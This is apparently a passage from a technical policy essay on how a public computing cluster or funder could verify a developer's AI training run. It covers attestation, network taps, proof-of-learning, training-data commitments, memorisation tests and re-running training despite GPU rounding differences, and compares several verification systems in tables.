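Confidential computing stops administrators from seeing inside a job. This protects the developer's weights, but it also means an operator can record which programs ran only by putting the recording software inside the protected virtual machine, where the attestation report covers it. Nvidia also disables detailed GPU profiling in this mode because the measurements could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid were still able to read power draw and utilisation, so simpler monitoring should keep working.

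Who can log in to the virtual machine also matters, because the CPU's report describes the machine only at launch. A developer with administrator rights inside it can replace the training program a minute later, and the report will still be valid.

### One server or a whole cluster

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support multi-GPU jobs. He was discussing the H100 and relied on an earlier proposal for governance hardware. Asad and Grunseid ran both training and inference in confidential mode across eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs in one server. Ansari's statement is therefore out of date for a single Blackwell server.

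They compared each confidential run with an ordinary one on the same machine:

| Workload on eight B200s | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Model of about 43 billion parameters, only part of it active for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The delay came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. The arithmetic itself ran at practically full speed.

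For inference, the penalty was 1–3% with well-configured software but 30–40% with some standard software. One reason is that every instruction the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 180 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long as in ordinary mode when the instructions were sent one at a time, and 1.04 times as long when they were bundled. An operator that finds confidential computing very slow should therefore check the software before giving up on it.

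Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, though they report high ones too. They measured only speed, assumed the security holds, and left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

The example run needs 64 servers, which is much harder. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data quickly. Confidential mode blocks this on the system Asad and Grunseid used, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU, with encryption on the way. They didn't measure how much this slows a job, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

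The example model's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, and the 64 servers have to combine their gradients at every step. If each server divides the work among its eight GPUs, each GPU has to send about 4 gigabytes and receive as much. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second between CPU and GPU in confidential mode, so

$$\frac{4 \text{ GB}}{10 \text{ GB/s}} = 0.4 \text{ s}$$

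if sending and receiving happen at the same time, and 0.8 seconds if they don't. An ordinary training step takes only 0.95 seconds. With direct access and a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, the exchange would take about 0.08 seconds. The program could hide some of the delay by computing while it waits, but the run would probably still slow down a lot.

A newer standard, TDISP, could bring the network card inside the protected boundary and restore direct access, but Asad and Grunseid say the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet available for their system.

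Attestation without protected memory scales much better because each node signs its own report. A 64-node job needs 64 TPM reports, which a checking service can easily handle. Each node should also include a public key in its report, and the nodes should use these keys to recognise each other during the job so that an unattested machine can't join.

A public cluster could therefore attest the nodes of a large training run with measured boot and keep confidential mode for jobs that fit on one server, such as most fine-tuning. Even single-server confidential mode depends on the hardware. Isambard-AI's GH200 chips combine an H100-generation GPU with an Arm-based Nvidia processor, so they can't run Intel's or AMD's protected virtual machines. Isambard-AI would probably have to rely on measured boot for jobs of any size.

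### Older GPUs

States keep supercomputers for years, so many public clusters will have GPUs without full protection for some time. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) reports that the V100 and A100 have no trusted execution environment (TEE), and that confidential mode slows training substantially on the H100 and H200. The paper proposes using the CPU's TEE to supervise the GPUs without having to trust them.

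This design is meant to check claims that a model was trained with *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much the model can reveal about any one person's data. At every step, the program caps each record's influence on the gradient and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim it was added.

Running all of the training inside the CPU's TEE would prevent this, but it was 8 to 9.2 times slower than ordinary GPU training on the language models they tested. In their design, the GPUs compute the gradients while the TEE holds the model, generates the random numbers and adds the noise. The TEE also recomputes a random selection of the GPUs' results to check them. This added only 4.4–14.9% to the training time.

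The TEE has to tolerate small differences, because CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently. A cheating company could hide small changes to the gradient within that tolerance. The TEE therefore keeps a running total of the differences it finds in the steps it checks, and limits that total.

A company that cheats in only a few steps may also escape the random checks. Ge and colleagues tried several ways of steering the model with false gradients. When they falsified fewer than 50 steps, less than 1% of each language-model run, the cheating barely improved the model and leaked no measurable extra information about individuals. The researchers don't claim that every attack would be as harmless.

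That result won't carry over to other claims about training. Capping each record's influence limits how much one bad step can harm privacy, but it doesn't keep forbidden text out. In the example run, 50 steps contain 200 million tokens, enough for a couple of thousand books. A check that misses 50 steps would be too weak to verify a developer's promise not to train on pirated novels.

### What a valid report leaves open

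Even with the newest hardware, an attestation report covers only what the machine loaded, not what the software did next. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, write in *WarpGuard* (2026) that GPU attestation checks a program only when it loads and gives no guarantees about its behaviour as it runs. An attacker who exploits a bug in an approved program could change what it does without changing its hash.

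On a public cluster, false descriptions are probably a more common problem than sophisticated attacks. A developer can label a dataset "licensed news articles" when it contains something else, and the hardware will still sign the dataset's hash. An auditor can check the label only if the developer has kept the data.

All of these reports rely on the manufacturer's keys. Somebody who stole Nvidia's signing keys could create valid reports for GPUs that don't exist. A government might also force a manufacturer in its own country to sign something false, which matters if the verifier is another government. Ansari notes that because the cryptography is partly built into the chip, fixing a weakness in one of its methods might require new hardware rather than a software update.

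Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. On a public cluster, the operator's staff have that access and developers don't. Attestation is therefore weakest against the operator's staff, whom it is mainly meant to check, unless someone else helps control access to the machines. A funder could require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server, and have an outside body keep the camera recordings.

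If the state rents GPUs from a commercial cloud, it may not get any attestation reports. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) shows that a customer can still check the type of GPU from small differences in memory timing, and its rough location from network delays. Their location estimate for one rented B200 was within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The method doesn't check the firmware.

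### Watching the network instead

Cankaya doesn't think rival states will accept attestation from commercial chips at all. He doubts that they would trust manufacturers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own, and points out that a factory can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. His taps on the network cables would work roughly like this:

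1. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, copies the traffic on a network cable. A simple device with no changeable software hashes the copy. This device is the *network tap*.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner of the machines receives the same hashes and recomputes them to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The owner stores the traffic, or keeps everything needed to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what each part of it was.
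4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a sealed-off group of computers in the same building.
5. At least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and redo the computation. They release a short result only if they agree.

An owner who can't produce traffic that matches a hash fails the check. If the traffic matches but the recomputed answer doesn't, the cause could be a false description or a technical fault, and both sides have to investigate. If 1% of the records are false and every check of a false record exposes it, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

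Nobody has tested this design as a whole. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks readers to point out flaws. He wants a system that operators could install within months, using existing parts. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that states can't verify rules about data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. States would need purpose-built verification hardware, among other things.

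Training is particularly hard to monitor with network taps. By default, Cankaya's taps cover only the link that carries requests, logins and files between a group of servers and the outside. This suits inference, because the questions and answers pass through that link. In a training run, the gradients travel over a separate network between the GPUs, and the checkpoints go over the storage network. In the example run, 512 GPUs each send about 4 gigabytes per step for 250,000 steps, or roughly 500 petabytes in total, which is too much to store for an audit.

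Cankaya suggests either sampling the traffic on these faster networks or drawing the monitored boundary around the entire cluster used for a run. On a public cluster, this boundary would also include many other users' logins, files and jobs, and somebody would have to store and explain all of their traffic. A whole-cluster boundary would suit a machine reserved for one developer much better.

An operator could still use a small part of the idea. Developers often copy files in and out of a public cluster through dedicated transfer servers, and the operator could hash each file that passes through them. For the example run, the files might be 4 terabytes of training data coming in and 16 gigabytes of weights going out. A developer could encrypt the weights first so that their hash matched nothing in the record, but the operator would have good reason to ask about a 16-gigabyte file that nobody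 can identify and that leaves just after a training run ends.

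## Recording the training run: checkpoints, data order and proof-of-learning

With attestation, a verifier may know which program ran, which files it could read and which checkpoint it saved, but not what happened during the 250,000 training steps before that checkpoint. The developer can provide much of the missing information by recording the training in enough detail for someone else to recompute any part of it.

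### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced a record of this kind for two purposes. A company whose model has been stolen could use it to show that it trained the model, and a customer who pays somebody else to train a model could check that they did the work. The trainer keeps a *proof-of-learning*, which has four parts:

$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$$

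Here $\mathbb{W}$ is a series of checkpoints saved every $k$ steps. $\mathbb{I}$ lists which pieces of data went into each batch, $\mathbb{H}$ holds hashes of those pieces, and $\mathbb{A}$ holds the settings, such as the model's architecture, the optimizer and the learning rate.

To check one stretch, the verifier loads the recorded checkpoint $W_t$, runs the next $k$ steps on the recorded batches and gets weights $W'_{t+k}$. The record passes if

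$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance for rounding differences between machines. In a valid proof every stretch passes, and the first checkpoint is either freshly random or comes with a valid proof of its own.

The trainer can keep the data private until a verifier asks for it, but has to publish the hashes first. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could wait for the verifier's questions and then make up data to fit them.

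Jia and colleagues wanted checking a training record to take no more computation than training, and forging one to take at least as much. They expected this because training is much harder to reverse than to run. Suppose a thief with only the final weights tries to reconstruct their training history. The gradient needed to undo a step depends on the weights before that step, so the thief has to guess them, and testing each guess takes about as much computation as a training step. Reversing 250,000 steps would therefore take at least as much computation as the original training, and the thief would still have to arrive at initial weights that look freshly random.

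Later researchers nevertheless produced forgeries that cost less than training.

Even if the argument had held, it would have been of limited use to a funding agency. It concerned a thief who never trained the model and wants to avoid the computation that training requires. A lying developer on a public cluster did train the model but wants to misreport what went into it, and may be willing to use extra compute to make the lie convincing.

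### Fixing the seed and the data order

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) replied with a stricter goal called *proof-of-training-data*. The verifier should be able to tell which data produced a model even if the developer uses as much compute as is feasible to deceive it. They don't claim to have reached this goal, and describe their tests as an opening proposal without a proof of security.

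The developer gives the verifier a training transcript $T = \{D, M, \mathcal{W}\}$. $D$ is the training data, $M$ is everything needed to repeat the run (architecture, optimizer, loss function, random seeds and possibly details of the hardware and software), and $\mathcal{W}$ is the series of checkpoints.

A forger benefits from being able to choose convenient starting weights or a convenient data order, so Choi and colleagues take both choices away. The developer hashes every piece of data $d_1, \ldots, d_a$, joins the hashes together with a 32-bit number $s_{\text{rand}}$, and hashes the result:

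$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

This is the seed for the whole run. Public random-number generators turn it into the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer keeps the last part of the ordered data out of training as a *validation set*. Anyone with the hashes can recompute the seed and check that the developer used it.

If the developer later swaps one document for another, the seed changes completely, and so do the starting weights and the order of all the other documents. A false dataset would therefore produce an order that doesn't match the checkpoints. The extra number $s_{\text{rand}}$ lets an honest developer try several runs on the same data.

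### Traces of recent data

To check the order without re-running the training, Choi and colleagues use a small side effect of training. For a while after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this *memorisation* of a passage $d$ at checkpoint $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on the validation set} - \text{loss on } d.$$

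The useful quantity is the increase in $\mathcal{M}$ from one checkpoint to the next. This increase should be large for passages the model trained on between those checkpoints and close to zero for other passages.

The verifier takes a sample of passages that the developer claims to have used in one stretch, and counts how many have a bigger rise than the median training passage. If the claimed order were unrelated to the real one, about half would. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a billion, so the claimed order is almost certainly related to the real one.

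A second test estimates how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the level below which the lowest 10% of validation passages fall, then counts how many of the claimed training passages fall below the same level. Skipped passages behave like validation passages, because the model saw neither. So if the developer skipped a share $\kappa$ of the claimed data,

$$\kappa \le \frac{\text{share of claimed passages below the level}}{\text{share of validation passages below the level}}.$$

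If 2% of the claimed passages fall below the cutoff, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the passages it claimed to train on. The true figure could be zero, because some passages the model did train on will also fall below the cutoff. A high ratio is a reason to re-run that stretch of training, but it doesn't prove cheating.

### Two experiments on language models

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. On average, the model fitted each stretch of data best at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on it. The pattern disappeared when they tested the checkpoints against a different data order.

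The same effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of models for which the non-profit EleutherAI published the checkpoints and the exact data order. It was present in models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones. It seemed to weaken towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

Using GPT-2, they also simulated several kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | What the tests showed |
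|---|---|
| The record switches from one run to another halfway | An abrupt jump in the weights, and no trace of the data before the switch |
| Invented checkpoints with a smooth loss curve | No trace of the data that supposedly produced them |
| The developer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a stretch | A higher estimate of skipped data than in an honest run |
| The developer secretly added 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, to one stretch | Nothing in the memorisation tests, but an unusually large change in the weights |

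The verifier can't test whether the model memorised secretly added data without knowing what that data is. The only remaining clue is the size of the weight change, which a developer could shrink by leaving out an equal amount of declared data. The test for skipped data should then show a difference.

These results are encouraging, but the example run is much larger. Its model has 8 billion parameters, and each stretch of 1,000 steps contains 4 billion tokens, about eight times as many as in the GPT-2 experiment. Traces of a passage near the start of a stretch would have longer to fade, although they should be stronger in the larger model. An operator should try the tests on an honestly reported run of similar size before using them to accuse anyone.

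The new tests require as little as 1.3% of the training compute, assuming the verifier samples 1% of the data. In the preprint, Choi and colleagues count four loss calculations for each sampled share, each using a third as much compute as a training step on the same data, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$. For the example run this is about 450 GPU-hours, excluding any re-runs of suspicious stretches.

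### What the tests miss

A developer who adds a modest amount of data in a few stretches of training would probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues accept that their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or a backdoor inserted through a few examples. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. A developer might hide larger changes by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the recorded one, a possibility they leave to future work.

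The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs. The model produces these outputs during training, so the developer can't fix the data in advance. This is a serious limitation, since developers now routinely use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. Developers can still log the outputs as they appear, but the seed won't protect that part of the record.

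The verifier also needs to see the data, code and weights. This is easier on a public cluster because the files are already there. The developer could give outsiders only hashes and let the verifier open the files on the cluster, on the same type of GPU the developer used.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security 2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues argue that existing schemes rest on intuition and experimental observation rather than on a clear analysis of which attacks they can resist. They write that the weakness of schemes based on re-running training "has not been fixed yet". They also defeated a newer scheme that uses only statistics of the checkpoints. One of its measures should be lower for an honest record than for a forgery, but it was 0.021 for the honest record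 and 0.019 for the forgery.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Choi and colleagues that their defences beat every published attack. The conflict may arise partly because those defences require the developer to accept rules about the seed before training. A funder can impose such rules in an offer letter, but Chang and colleagues have ownership disputes in mind, and a court can't impose the rules on a model that has already been trained.

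In their solution, the verifier constructs artificial data that would lead training through the same checkpoints. If the record is honest, this data should resemble real data closely enough to train a fairly good new model. They tested the method on small image-recognition networks, with one honest record and seven forged ones. The honest record ranked first in every setting when the artificial dataset was at its largest, but a forgery sometimes ranked first with smaller datasets. The method is designed to pick the real owner from several claimants. A funder usually has one record and wants to know whether it is true, so the method would need substantial changes for that use.

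*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing schemes take a lot of computation to check, expose the training data and can be forged. It proposes that the developer divide training into stages and hide a mark in the weights at each stage, derived from a hash of the previous stage. Checking the marks took 1.5–10% of the computation of traditional methods and required no training data. But forging a proof took only 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing an honest one, which wouldn't deter a well-funded developer. The marks are evidence of work and ownership, so a funder can learn little from them about the training data.

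The thesis *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (2026) also gives compute as the main drawback of checking by re-running, which it finds takes nearly as much as the full training run for large models. That is true if the verifier re-runs everything. Checking a sample takes much less compute but misses some false claims.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. They attacked proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and one other method with small, targeted changes to training that altered selected predictions but barely affected the model's overall performance. Each method failed in at least one setting. The failure of proof-of-training-data is not very surprising, since Choi and colleagues had already warned about small changes and backdoors.

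Su and colleagues' own system, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights, because routine processing of the gradient can make a deviation harder to see in the weights. None of their attacks succeeded against OVIG, but they designed both the system and the attacks, so others should try to break it. It added 14.3% to the computation. OVIG is meant for customers who send their own data and a known starting model to an outside company for further training. It doesn't address the case where the developer supplies the data and may lie about it, as on a public cluster.

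OVIG requires the developer to commit to all its evidence before anyone chooses which parts to check. If the developer knew the choice beforehand, it could do those parts honestly and cheat in the others. This requirement would work for a funder without the rest of the system.

### Recording the example run

A developer training the 8-billion-parameter model could combine these ideas with the cluster's log as follows.

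**Before the run**

1. The developer cuts the trillion tokens into 250 million sequences of 4,000 tokens and hashes each one. The hashes take up 8 gigabytes. The developer builds a Merkle tree from them and commits to its root.
2. The operator replies with the random number $s_{\text{rand}}$. Choi and colleagues let the developer choose it, but then a dishonest developer could try up to 4.3 billion seeds and keep the most convenient.
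3. The developer computes the seed, generates the starting weights and the data order, and files a hash of the starting checkpoint.
4. The developer also commits to the code, the container and the settings, including the learning-rate schedule, the number format and the way the program divides the work among the 512 GPUs.

**During the run**

1. Every 1,000 steps, the program saves a full checkpoint of 112 gigabytes. Each of the 64 nodes hashes its own share, which takes about two seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, and the program combines the results into one hash.
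2. The program sends that hash to the log with the job number, the step number and the position in the data.
3. If the developer changes a setting or skips a bad batch, the program logs the change at once. After a crash, it logs which checkpoint it resumed from and keeps the entries for the steps it lost.

**At the end**

1. The developer files hashes of the last full checkpoint and of the 16-gigabyte weights file for release. These are different files, so their hashes won't match, but a verifier with the checkpoint can extract the weights and compare them.
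2. The developer signs a closing statement that lists the three job numbers, the number of steps and all the earlier commitments.
3. The verifier chooses which stretches to examine, and the developer stores the files for the agreed number of years.

Filing hashes during the run matters because the developer has to commit to checkpoint 40 before anyone knows what checkpoint 250 will look like, so they can't start from the finished model and invent a history for it. They could still train the model elsewhere beforehand and fake this run, but they would have to keep 512 GPUs convincingly busy for 66 hours.

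The interval between checkpoints determines how much storage the record needs and how much work it takes to check one stretch:

| Checkpoint every | Number saved | Storage | Hashes | Re-running one stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 250 | 28 TB | 8 KB | about 135 GPU-hours |
| 100 steps | 2,500 | 280 TB | 80 KB | about 13.5 GPU-hours |

For most projects, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps is probably the better choice. The developer would gain little by hashing one every 100 steps and then deleting nine out of ten, because rounding differences would change the hashes of recomputed checkpoints even in an honest run. Deng and colleagues also point out this problem.

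A better way to save space is to discard the optimizer's state from most checkpoints. A verifier needs that state only to restart training. The memorisation tests need only the weights, and 250 copies of those take up 4 terabytes. Once the verifier has chosen, say, ten stretches to re-run, the developer could keep the full checkpoints at the start of those ten and only the weights from the others. This would shrink the record from 28 terabytes to about 5. Nobody could re-run a different stretch later, however, so this would be unwise if a dispute seemed likely.

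### Where the starting weights came from

A record that begins at step 0 does not cover anything that happened to the weights before then. If they came from an earlier model, they already contain everything that model learned.

Jia and colleagues suggest a statistical test for developers' claims to have started from random weights. The verifier checks whether each layer's weights follow the declared random distribution. In their experiments, this test could distinguish fresh weights from weights with very little training. On average, one image-recognition network failed it after seven training steps and another after one. Choi and colleagues warn that such tests are loose enough for a forger to exploit. The seed Choi and colleagues use gives a much stronger check, because the verifier can regenerate the starting weights and compare them directly.

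Neither check helps when the developer openly starts from an existing model, as most developers do. Jia and colleagues propose a *chain of trust* for this case, in which the existing model and every model it came from also need valid proofs. Each link lowers the chance of passing. If an honest record passes 95% of the time, a chain of three passes about 86% of the time ($0.95^3$), so a funder should expect some honest developers to fail.

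The bigger problem is that many models have no such proof. Suppose the developer downloads an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on one trillion more. A perfect record of the second run covers only a sixteenth of the total training. The developer can file a hash of the downloaded file to identify the starting point, but may have to record the model's earlier history as "unknown". A funder that needs to know more should decide in advance which starting models it will accept.

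A new model may also pick up some of an earlier model's abilities from training on text that the earlier model wrote, even if the new model's starting weights were random.

### What a data hash leaves open

A verifier who wants to know what is in the committed dataset still has to read it, and hashes are of little use for searching it. The hash of a well-known novel won't appear in the record if the developer removed the title page or split the text into sequences of 4,000 tokens. The verifier has to turn the tokens back into text and search for passages from the novel. This is feasible with 4 terabytes of data but can miss translations and close paraphrases.

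Searching also can't show whether the developer was allowed to use what the verifier finds. One company may have licensed the novel and another may have taken it from a pirate site, but their files could be identical. A funder could ask the developer to list where each part of the dataset came from, when they collected it and what right they had to use it, and to commit to that list and the licences before training. The list would still be the developer's own account, but the developer couldn't rewrite it after somebody complained.

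## Checking the record by re-running parts of the training

After a developer files hashes of the data, the settings and 250 checkpoints, they can't rewrite the record, but it may have been false from the start. A verifier can check it by re-running parts of the training.

### Re-running one stretch

In the example run, each stretch between two checkpoints is 1,000 steps long. A check could go as follows:

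1. The developer files the last hash and signs the closing statement. Only then does anybody choose which stretches to re-run.
2. The verifier draws stretches at random. Su and colleagues take the seed for the draw from a hash of the developer's commitments joined to a public random value that appears only afterwards. Neither side can steer the draw, and anyone can repeat it.
3. The developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of the stretch, and the verifier checks their hashes.
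4. The verifier rebuilds the batches from the recorded data order, loads the opening checkpoint and runs the recorded code for 1,000 steps.
5. The verifier compares the result with the closing checkpoint.

This takes 16 minutes on 512 GPUs, or about 17 hours on one server with eight, if that server works as efficiently.

The comparison has to cover the optimizer's averages as well as the weights, because a developer could tamper with only the averages in a checkpoint. A re-run of the next stretch would start from the false averages and reproduce their effect. Only a re-run of the stretch before that checkpoint could expose them, by producing different averages.

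Someone should also inspect the training code. Text hidden in it could teach the model things that appear in no batch, and a re-run would reproduce the effect. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this by measuring the size of the program that computes each update, to rule out a secret dataset inside it.

### Why honest re-runs disagree

Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. If the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact answer is −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0 instead of 1.

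A GPU does thousands of additions at the same time, and different GPUs group them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) attribute this partly to chips having different numbers of processing units, so that software divides the work differently, and partly to delays in fetching data from memory, which can change the order of the additions. They trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software version, the same random seed, and library settings meant to make results repeatable. The models performed about equally well overall but could give very different predictions.

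The number of GPUs matters too, because a verifier who uses eight GPUs to re-run a stretch of training that used 512 will add up the gradients in different groups. A library update can have the same effect if it introduces a faster way to multiply matrices.

The differences begin in the last digits and grow because each training step builds on the one before. Honest developers would therefore fail a check that compared hashes. The verifier has to accept small differences, prevent them, or reproduce the original rounding exactly.

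### Accepting small differences

Proof-of-learning needs a tolerance wide enough for honest rounding differences, which may also leave room for deliberate changes. Su and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using an attack that nudges the gradient to change selected predictions while staying within the tolerance. The attack never worked when the verifier compared the weights after every step. It worked 31% of the time with 400 steps between comparisons, and always with 2,000. Longer stretches need a wider tolerance because honest differences build up. The example's 1,000-step stretches fall between the 400-step and 2,000-step cases.

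Testing the finished model wouldn't have revealed the attack. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues changed all ten of their target predictions in an image classifier, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

The paper's own system, OVIG, first measures how much honest runs differ. Someone trains honestly for a short while, repeats those steps on several types of GPU (ten in the experiments, including one from AMD), and records how far apart the gradients are. In the resulting profile, for instance, half of the gradient's entries might differ by less than one amount and 90% by less than another. OVIG triples these limits as a safety margin. The verifier then re-runs a stretch of training, computes the gradient at both the recorded and the recomputed weights on the same batch, and rejects the stretch if the differences exceed any of the tripled limits. This comparison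 can reveal a few heavily altered entries that a single total distance can hide. The attack never succeeded against OVIG, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints.

A profile's reliability depends on the runs used to build it. Su and colleagues warn that a profile may become invalid after a substantial change to the model, software or hardware. They also exclude attacks on the optimizer's state. On a public cluster, the operator or an auditor should take the measurements, because a developer could exaggerate the measured differences and so widen the limits.

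### Forcing the same order of additions

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead prevents differences between honest runs. Its RepOps library fixes the order of additions on every GPU. In matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps can compute the entries in any order or all at once, but it always adds the products within an entry in the same order. Honest runs then match to the last bit, even on different types of GPU, so comparing their hashes is enough.

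However, RepOps is not yet practical for a training run like the example. It so far works only on a single GPU, and only in 32-bit arithmetic because fewer chips follow the common standard in 16 bits. The H100's peak in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 67 TFLOP/s, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. At the same efficiency, the example run would therefore need about 500,000 GPU-hours instead of 33,700, before counting the time RepOps itself adds.

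On a public cluster, a verifier may be able to reproduce the training exactly, since it can use the same type and number of GPUs and the same software as the developer. In a small test on the same hardware, Liu and Sharma got training results that were identical to the last bit. But they used at most two GPUs, and with 512 the network also has to combine the gradients in a fixed order. An operator should test exact reproduction at full scale before requiring it. The developer would need to turn on the settings that make training repeatable from the first step, and these usually slow training somewhat.

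Verde uses RepOps to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to two or more companies, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The companies send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee looks for the first one that differs. The companies then re-run the part of the job just before that checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until the referee finds the first step where their results differ. They split that step into single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and hash the inputs and outputs of each. The referee only has to recompute the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs differ.

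The referee accepts the honest result if at least one company is honest, but will accept a false one if all of them lie. A funder is unlikely to pay for the whole example run twice, but the same search is useful when a verifier's re-run does not match a developer's record.

### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let the developer and the auditor use different GPUs. Both compute with more digits than they need and round back after each operation, which removes most differences between their results because those differences start in the extra digits. A difference can survive when a number lies almost exactly between two rounded values, so the developer records which way those numbers were rounded and the auditor rounds them the same way.

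Suppose both sides round to whole numbers. The developer's GPU computes 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the verifier's computes 2.5001, which rounds to 3. If the developer has recorded "down", the verifier can round down and also get 2. The developer records the direction only for numbers near the midpoint between two whole numbers, and the verifier rounds the others normally. Following a recorded direction for every number would cause new errors. If the developer got 2.0001 and the verifier got 1.9999, for example, rounding both down would give 2 and 1.

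With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on three types of GPU. The method works only if the differences never spread beyond the extra digits, and Arun and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee this. It also takes a lot of storage. Arun and colleagues put the rounding record at 18 MB per step for a version of the language model GPT-2. At that rate, 250,000 steps would produce 4.5 terabytes, and the example model would probably produce more because it is much larger than GPT-2.

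### Imitating the chip

With Hawkeye, the developer trains normally and the verifier imitates the developer's GPU on an ordinary processor. Nvidia doesn't fully document how its matrix-multiplication circuits round, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by testing them with chosen numbers. For example, they added large values that cancel each other out to tiny ones, and checked which tiny values remained in the sum. They found that the A100's generation adds 16 products in two stages and keeps 24 bits, while the H100's adds all 16 at once and keeps 25. Their imitation matched the real chips exactly in 100,000 random tests on small matrices.

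Hawkeye is far too slow to check whole stretches of training. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 41–53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, a processor for personal computers. At that speed, a single step of the example run would take about two years. Badash and colleagues leave further optimisation to future work, and they haven't covered attention, a central operation in language models, or tested a complete model. For now, Hawkeye would be most useful to the referee at the end of a search like Verde's, when only one multiplication is in dispute.

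### Checking during the run

Training Witnesses avoids most of the rounding problem by repeating steps immediately, on the same GPUs. A recording program runs next to the training program. For every step, it records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the update. It draws a random number only after recording these, and uses it to decide whether to check the step, which it does 1% of the time. To check a step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results. It signs all of this and adds it to a hash chain, which a verifier can check later without a GPU.

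The recorder also hashes every fixed-length run of consecutive tokens in each batch. A verifier can therefore search for a known passage even if the developer split the text in unusual places, which a hash of each whole sequence doesn't allow.

The recorder runs on the developer's own machine, so a dishonest developer could try to steal its signing keys. Liu and Sharma scramble the part of the program that holds the keys and assume that nobody can unscramble it. To test this, they had an AI coding agent try to forge a record, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They say they haven't done a full professional security audit, so a funder shouldn't rely on the scrambling yet. On a public cluster, the operator could run the recorder as part of the attested system software, where the developer can't reach its keys. This would take some redesign because the current version shares a process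 with the developer's code.

| System | Guarantee | Largest model tested | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Exact match, if the differences stay within the extra digits | 117 million parameters | 20–40% more time, according to Arun and colleagues, plus the rounding record |
| Verde | The honest result wins if at least one trainer is honest | 8 billion (fine-tuning a small set of added weights), 1 billion (full training) | 126% for the 8-billion model and 67–374% for the 1-billion model, plus at least one more complete run |
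| Hawkeye | Exact match for matrix multiplications | No complete model | None for the developer, a very slow check for the verifier |
| OVIG | Rejects a re-run stretch whose gradients fall outside the honest range | 4 billion, mostly training only 25 million of them | 14.3% when five verifiers each check 5% of the run |
| Training Witnesses | Each false step has at most a 1% proven chance of detection, if the recorder is secure | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

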